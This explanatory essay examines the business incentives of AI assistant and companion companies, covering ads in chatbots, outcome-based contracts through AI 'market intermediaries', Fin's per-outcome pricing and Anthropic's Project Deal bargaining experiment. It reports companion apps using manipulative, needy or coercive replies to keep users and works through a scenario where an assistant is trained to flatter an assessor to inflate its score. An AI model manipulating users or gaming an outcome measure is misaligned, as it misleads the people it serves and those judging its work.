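The tactics carry a commercial risk. In a final experiment, people who received manipulative replies were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Subscription businesses lose money when people cancel, yet the tactics were common. The companies may have been looking at short-term activity, or the gains may have outweighed the cancellations. Or perhaps nobody chose the tactics, and models trained on emotional conversations picked up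 clinginess from people. One of the six apps, a wellness service called Flourish, showed no manipulation, which suggests that companion apps can operate without it.

Competition and lawsuits may punish the worst products, but slowly. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. The bankruptcy doesn't show that customers had turned against manipulative design, and the service is due to continue under a new owner.

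### How users have responded

Nothing published so far shows people leaving ChatGPT in large numbers because of ads. Its weekly audience grew from about 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in October, while ads spread to most of the countries where they now run. That growth could hide some departures, and the audience would probably have grown quickly anyway because the models improved so much.

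CNBC reported a BNP Paribas analysis in which Claude's daily users rose by 11% after its Super Bowl commercials. The commercials attacked ads in chatbots, but they also introduced Claude to many viewers who had never heard of it, so the rise is weak evidence about how users react to ads. A few weeks later, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app had jumped by 295% in a day. Users can evidently leave quickly when something angers them, but there was no comparable spike in removals after ads appeared in ChatGPT.

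Most of the evidence on trust comes from OpenAI. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures had remained strong. It didn't publish the measures, and a low dismissal rate can mean that people like the ads, ignore them or haven't noticed the button for dismissing them. The March figures also cover only the first six weeks, when ads were still scarce. Any loss of trust might come later and affect assistants in general, as Perplexity's executives feared. Comparing ChatGPT with its rivals wouldn't reveal a general loss.

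OpenAI could settle part of this by withholding ads from a random group of users for several years, as Facebook did, and letting outsiders study the results. It also already has a more direct measure of how much people mind ads, which is the share of free users who give up some of their daily messages to avoid them. That share would understate the objections of heavy users, who see the most ads but would also lose the most by opting out.

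## Paying suppliers for outcomes through market intermediaries

An outcome-based contract pays a supplier for a result instead of for time, access or use. Such a contract would make an AI company's income depend on whether its users end up better off, which neither advertising nor a flat subscription does. *Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 paper by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposes a way to bring these contracts to ordinary consumers. The institute is a nonprofit that studies how AI systems and markets could serve people's values.

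One proposal is a market intermediary, an AI agent that deals with suppliers on behalf of many consumers at once. It would ask people what they hope to get from a product, negotiate a contract with the supplier, check later whether people got what they hoped for, and pay the supplier accordingly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman gives the example of an intermediary that brings Anthropic 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. It would offer to pay more than the usual price if they made progress and less if they didn't.

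### The five parts

Klingefjord and Edelman describe five parts of an intermediary, using car repair as their example. For an AI assistant, the parts might work as follows.

The assessor interviews members when they join and again some months later to find out what they want and whether they are getting it. One member may want enough Spanish to talk to her in-laws, while another wants to finish his paperwork faster and have his evenings free. The assessor also records what each assistant company claims it can do.

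The bundler groups members with similar aims, so language learners, for example, can go to a company whose assistant teaches well. It can also group people whose lives affect one another. If a couple joined as a group, the contract could base payment on how both partners were doing, and a company would earn less if its assistant helped one partner win every argument.

The contract builder turns these aims into prices, with a floor that the supplier receives whatever happens and a ceiling that it receives for success. Suppose each member pays the intermediary $25 a month. One assistant company offers to take $10 for a member who misses her goal and $30 for one who reaches it. A second company offers $17 and $21. Their average income per member depends on how many succeed:

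| Members who reach their goals | Wide offer ($10 to $30) | Narrow offer ($17 to $21) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $16.00 | $18.20 |
| 60% | $22.00 | $19.40 |

The wide offer earns a company more only if over 44% of members succeed, so a company that makes it shows some confidence in its product. The intermediary keeps whatever is left of the $25 to pay for its interviews. If more than 75% of members succeeded under the wide offer, the intermediary would owe more than it had collected, so it would need reserves.

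The central mechanism assigns groups to companies based on their offers, the confidence they signal and their past results. The last part, working capital, covers the wait for payment. If serving a member costs $6 a month and the assessor needs six months to judge her progress, a company with 10,000 members will spend $360,000 before it knows what it has earned. The intermediary could lend it the money or insure it against a bad result. A small competitor of OpenAI might need this help, though OpenAI itself hardly would.

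### Why consumers rarely get such contracts

One obstacle to outcome-based contracts is the cost of measuring outcomes. It isn't worth paying an interviewer for an hour to find out whether a $20 subscription improved someone's evenings, so companies count subscriptions, which is much cheaper. A language model can now conduct the interview at very little cost, which is the main reason Klingefjord and Edelman think these contracts could spread.

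Consumers also have little bargaining power. A company with millions of customers writes one standard contract, which each customer can only accept or refuse. Klingefjord and Edelman doubt that personal AI agents would change this, because a company still has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. Customers gain some bargaining power by pooling, since 10,000 members paying $20 a month are worth $2.4 million a year, about as much as a good business customer. But that is less than 0.01% of the revenue OpenAI expects this year. A company might adjust its assistant's settings for a group that size, but it would change how it trains the model only for a much larger one.

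Even a large group could lose its leverage over time. One Meaning Alignment Institute reader pointed out that people get used to a particular assistant. If the intermediary tried to tighten its measures, the supplier could threaten to leave and sign up the members directly, and many of them would probably accept.

Suppliers usually know more than buyers about what their products do, and they own the data, so the intermediary is meant to collect its own data. Suppliers also dislike the risk of being paid by results, because results often depend on what the customer does, such as whether a gym member exercises or a student using an assistant revises. Pooling customers reduces the part of this risk that comes from luck. With one member, the company that made the wide offer gets either $10 or $30. With 10,000 members who each have an independent 60% chance of success, its average payment per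 member will almost always fall between $21.80 and $22.20. Pooling doesn't help if an exam gets harder for everyone, or if the plan mostly attracts people likely to fail.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that Edelman co-wrote, lists bargaining power, risk sharing and the way one person's flourishing depends on others as open questions. Bundling covers effects within a group but not those on outsiders, such as when a happy member uses his assistant to slander a politician.

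### Engines, patients and support tickets

Airlines have paid for engine maintenance by results for decades, under contracts known as "power by the hour". Serguei Netessine, who studies these contracts, told Knowledge at Wharton that the customer pays only when the equipment works. Under the older kind of contract, the airline pays for parts and labour, so the manufacturer earns money from breakdowns.

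*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) used data from a major engine manufacturer to estimate that engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under contracts that paid for performance. Because airlines chose their own contracts, the estimate relies on a statistical correction. The improvement seems to have come from more frequent and more careful scheduled maintenance. This is good evidence that paying for results can improve a product when buyer and seller are both experts and the result is easy to observe.

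Health care is a harder case, because patients differ and health takes years to change. In value-based care, an insurer or government ties payment to patients' health, often by giving doctors a budget for each patient and a bonus for good results. The record is mixed. Zirui Song and colleagues found in 2019 that one such contract in Massachusetts saved about 12% on medical claims over eight years, compared with similar patients in other states. But in 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the federal centre that tests new payment methods added $5.4 billion to government spending in its first decade.

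Health care also shows how suppliers can manipulate the starting point from which improvement is measured. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker patients, and these insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for comparable people. An intermediary that paid for improvement would give assistant companies a similar reason to make new members look worse off than they are.

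AI companies have begun to charge for customer service by outcome. Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from a business's customers, costs the business $0.99 per outcome. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom, which makes Fin, expected each resolved case to cost it $1.21 at first. Intercom therefore lost money on resolved cases, though Fin later became profitable. The paper also cites a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. In November 2026 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, announced plans that let companies pay only for outcomes. OpenAI has started offering some major customers similar terms, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

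Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if she doesn't reply for 24 hours after an answer. According to Fin's billing page, a frustrated customer who leaves can count as an "assumed resolution". Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 500 write back to say thanks and 170 stop replying. The business pays $663 for 670 outcomes. If half of those 170 customers had given up, about $84 of that would be for failures.

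Fin has some protection against this. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when it detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. But Fin itself does the detecting, and it earns nothing from a customer who asks for a human.

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reported an average resolution rate of 67%, which includes the silent departures. It also announced that the company would start charging for some cases that Fin hands over to staff, if the business has set Fin up to hand them over. The change is defensible, since an agent that gathers the details of a disputed payment saves someone time. But Intercom widened the definition of success after customers had signed up for the original one.

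In addition, businesses pay for Fin but their customers talk to it, so a business may be satisfied with a closed case even if its customer isn't. These businesses are also large enough to protect their own interests. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that if a few companies dominate the AI market, only users with market power will be able to negotiate payment by outcome. Intermediaries are supposed to give consumers that power.

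### Paying for a score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) identifies the main difficulty with paying suppliers for outcomes, which is that they may neglect whatever the payment doesn't measure. It discusses teachers whose pay depends on test results. Critics of such pay argue that it leads teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

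An assistant company could face the same choice. Say it has ten units of effort to divide between helping members and flattering the assessor. Flattering the assessor might mean training the assistant to make people feel, by the time of the interview, that they have come a long way. A unit of effort spent helping raises the score by 4, and a unit spent on flattery raises it by 6:

| Effort spent helping | Effort spent on flattery | Score |
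|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 60 |

If the intermediary pays $1,000 a point, the company earns $20,000 more from pure flattery than from pure help. Doubling the payment doubles the difference. In practice, the company would start with the easiest flattery and gain less from each further unit, so it would probably do some of both, but the payment would still draw effort away from helping.

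A supplier paid a flat fee earns nothing by flattering the assessor. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they enjoy it, and that they are willing to do whichever tasks the customer prefers. In one of their examples, a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if a job done without any such care is worthless, the best contract pays him a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if he doesn't mind taking risks.

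This suggests that an ordinary subscription could serve people better than an outcome-based contract with a poor measure. But a subscription rewards renewals, which are also an imperfect measure. The assessor's score is better only if it is harder than renewals to raise without helping anyone.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would be. Many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought a flattering model was objective, so an interviewer would probably hear good reports of one. People can also misjudge results when no flattery is involved. In a 2025 study by the evaluator METR, software developers thought AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed them down.

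Klingefjord and Edelman cite Holmstrom and Milgrom only to argue that monitoring has to be cheap. AI does make monitoring cheaper, but if flattery sways people's answers in the interviews, holding more interviews won't change the 4 and the 6.

### Audits, nonprofits and rivals

The institute replies that intermediaries would be audited nonprofits with transparent methods, and that several would compete in each market. It offers these safeguards mainly to keep intermediaries honest, and they do less to prevent a supplier from fooling an honest one.

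Audits could help with both problems if they also covered the suppliers. In the example, helping becomes the better strategy once the assessor can recognise and discount more than a third of the points gained by flattery, which brings the 6 below 4. Fines could have the same effect, but if auditors catch only one unit of flattery in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points. Fines would work well against crude cheating, such as bribing members for good reviews. They are harder to apply to an encouraging tone, which helps some people persevere and misleads others about their progress. Publishing the assessor's methods makes auditing easier but also shows suppliers what to aim for.

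A nonprofit has no owner who profits from inflating the scores, but its managers still need members and suppliers, and favorable results attract both. When the Meaning Alignment Institute raised money for a pilot, Klingefjord told a funder that it was also planning a for-profit spin-off, which it wanted to design carefully so that perverse incentives didn't take over.

Competition between intermediaries would reduce the number of people each one could bargain for, and it would discipline them only if members could tell good intermediaries from bad ones.

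Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies that might work better. One is to restrict what a supplier may do when its performance is hard to measure. For example, a contract could forbid an assistant from making people feel guilty for saying goodbye, and an auditor could check this by reading a sample of conversations. Another is to separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't. An intermediary could pay for each correctly completed tax return and pay a flat fee for marriage advice, preferably to a different company, so that the tax work doesn't draw effort away from the advice.

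### The pilot

The institute planned to test an intermediary on 200 people in the summer of 2025. It chose social life for the trial rather than AI assistants. The intermediary would learn what people found meaningful and direct money to the organisers of events and outings. The institute requested $185,000, including $20,000 for the AI system to spend, or $100 per participant. After trials with groups of 12 to 20, the researchers would compare the system's choices with people's ordinary spending and publish a paper.

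The project got its funding, and the Meaning Alignment Institute promised early results soon. In August 2025, its *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to test an app that suggests activities for friends. The contracting system was to follow once the app worked well. By April 2026, the institute had posted no results from the pilot in its newsletter, so no published evidence shows that a market intermediary of this kind works.

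Even a successful pilot would not have answered the measurement objection because, according to the funding request, its 200 participants would not include the bad actors and "system-gamers" who might ruin the scheme at a larger scale. On the podcast, Edelman similarly leaves the problem of bad faith to the many other researchers who work on trust between AI agents. The institute can't leave the problem entirely to others, because an intermediary that pays for results creates a new reason to cheat, though dividing up research this way is reasonable in general.

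### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic, one of the likely suppliers, ran the experiment that comes closest to showing how people fare when an AI agent makes deals for them. *Project Deal* (2026) describes this marketplace, held for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled with one another for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

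The agents could be good bargainers without knowing their clients well. One bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already had. An assessor that relied on short interviews could make a similar mistake about what people want from an assistant.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

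People with Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and people might pay more attention to a bad deal on a car than to a few dollars lost on a second-hand book. Even so, the result weakens the argument that competition would keep intermediaries honest, because members who can't tell that their agent is performing badly won't switch to a better one. The outcomes of an assistant subscription are also much harder to compare than the price of a bike.

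An intermediary for AI assistants would have a further disadvantage. It would probably run on a model from one of the companies it was bargaining with, and that company might keep a stronger model for its own negotiations.

Independent tests could make up for some of what members can't see. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on certifying agents that act loyally for the people they represent. A certifier could measure how well agents bargain by copying Anthropic's method and giving competing agents the same bike to sell.
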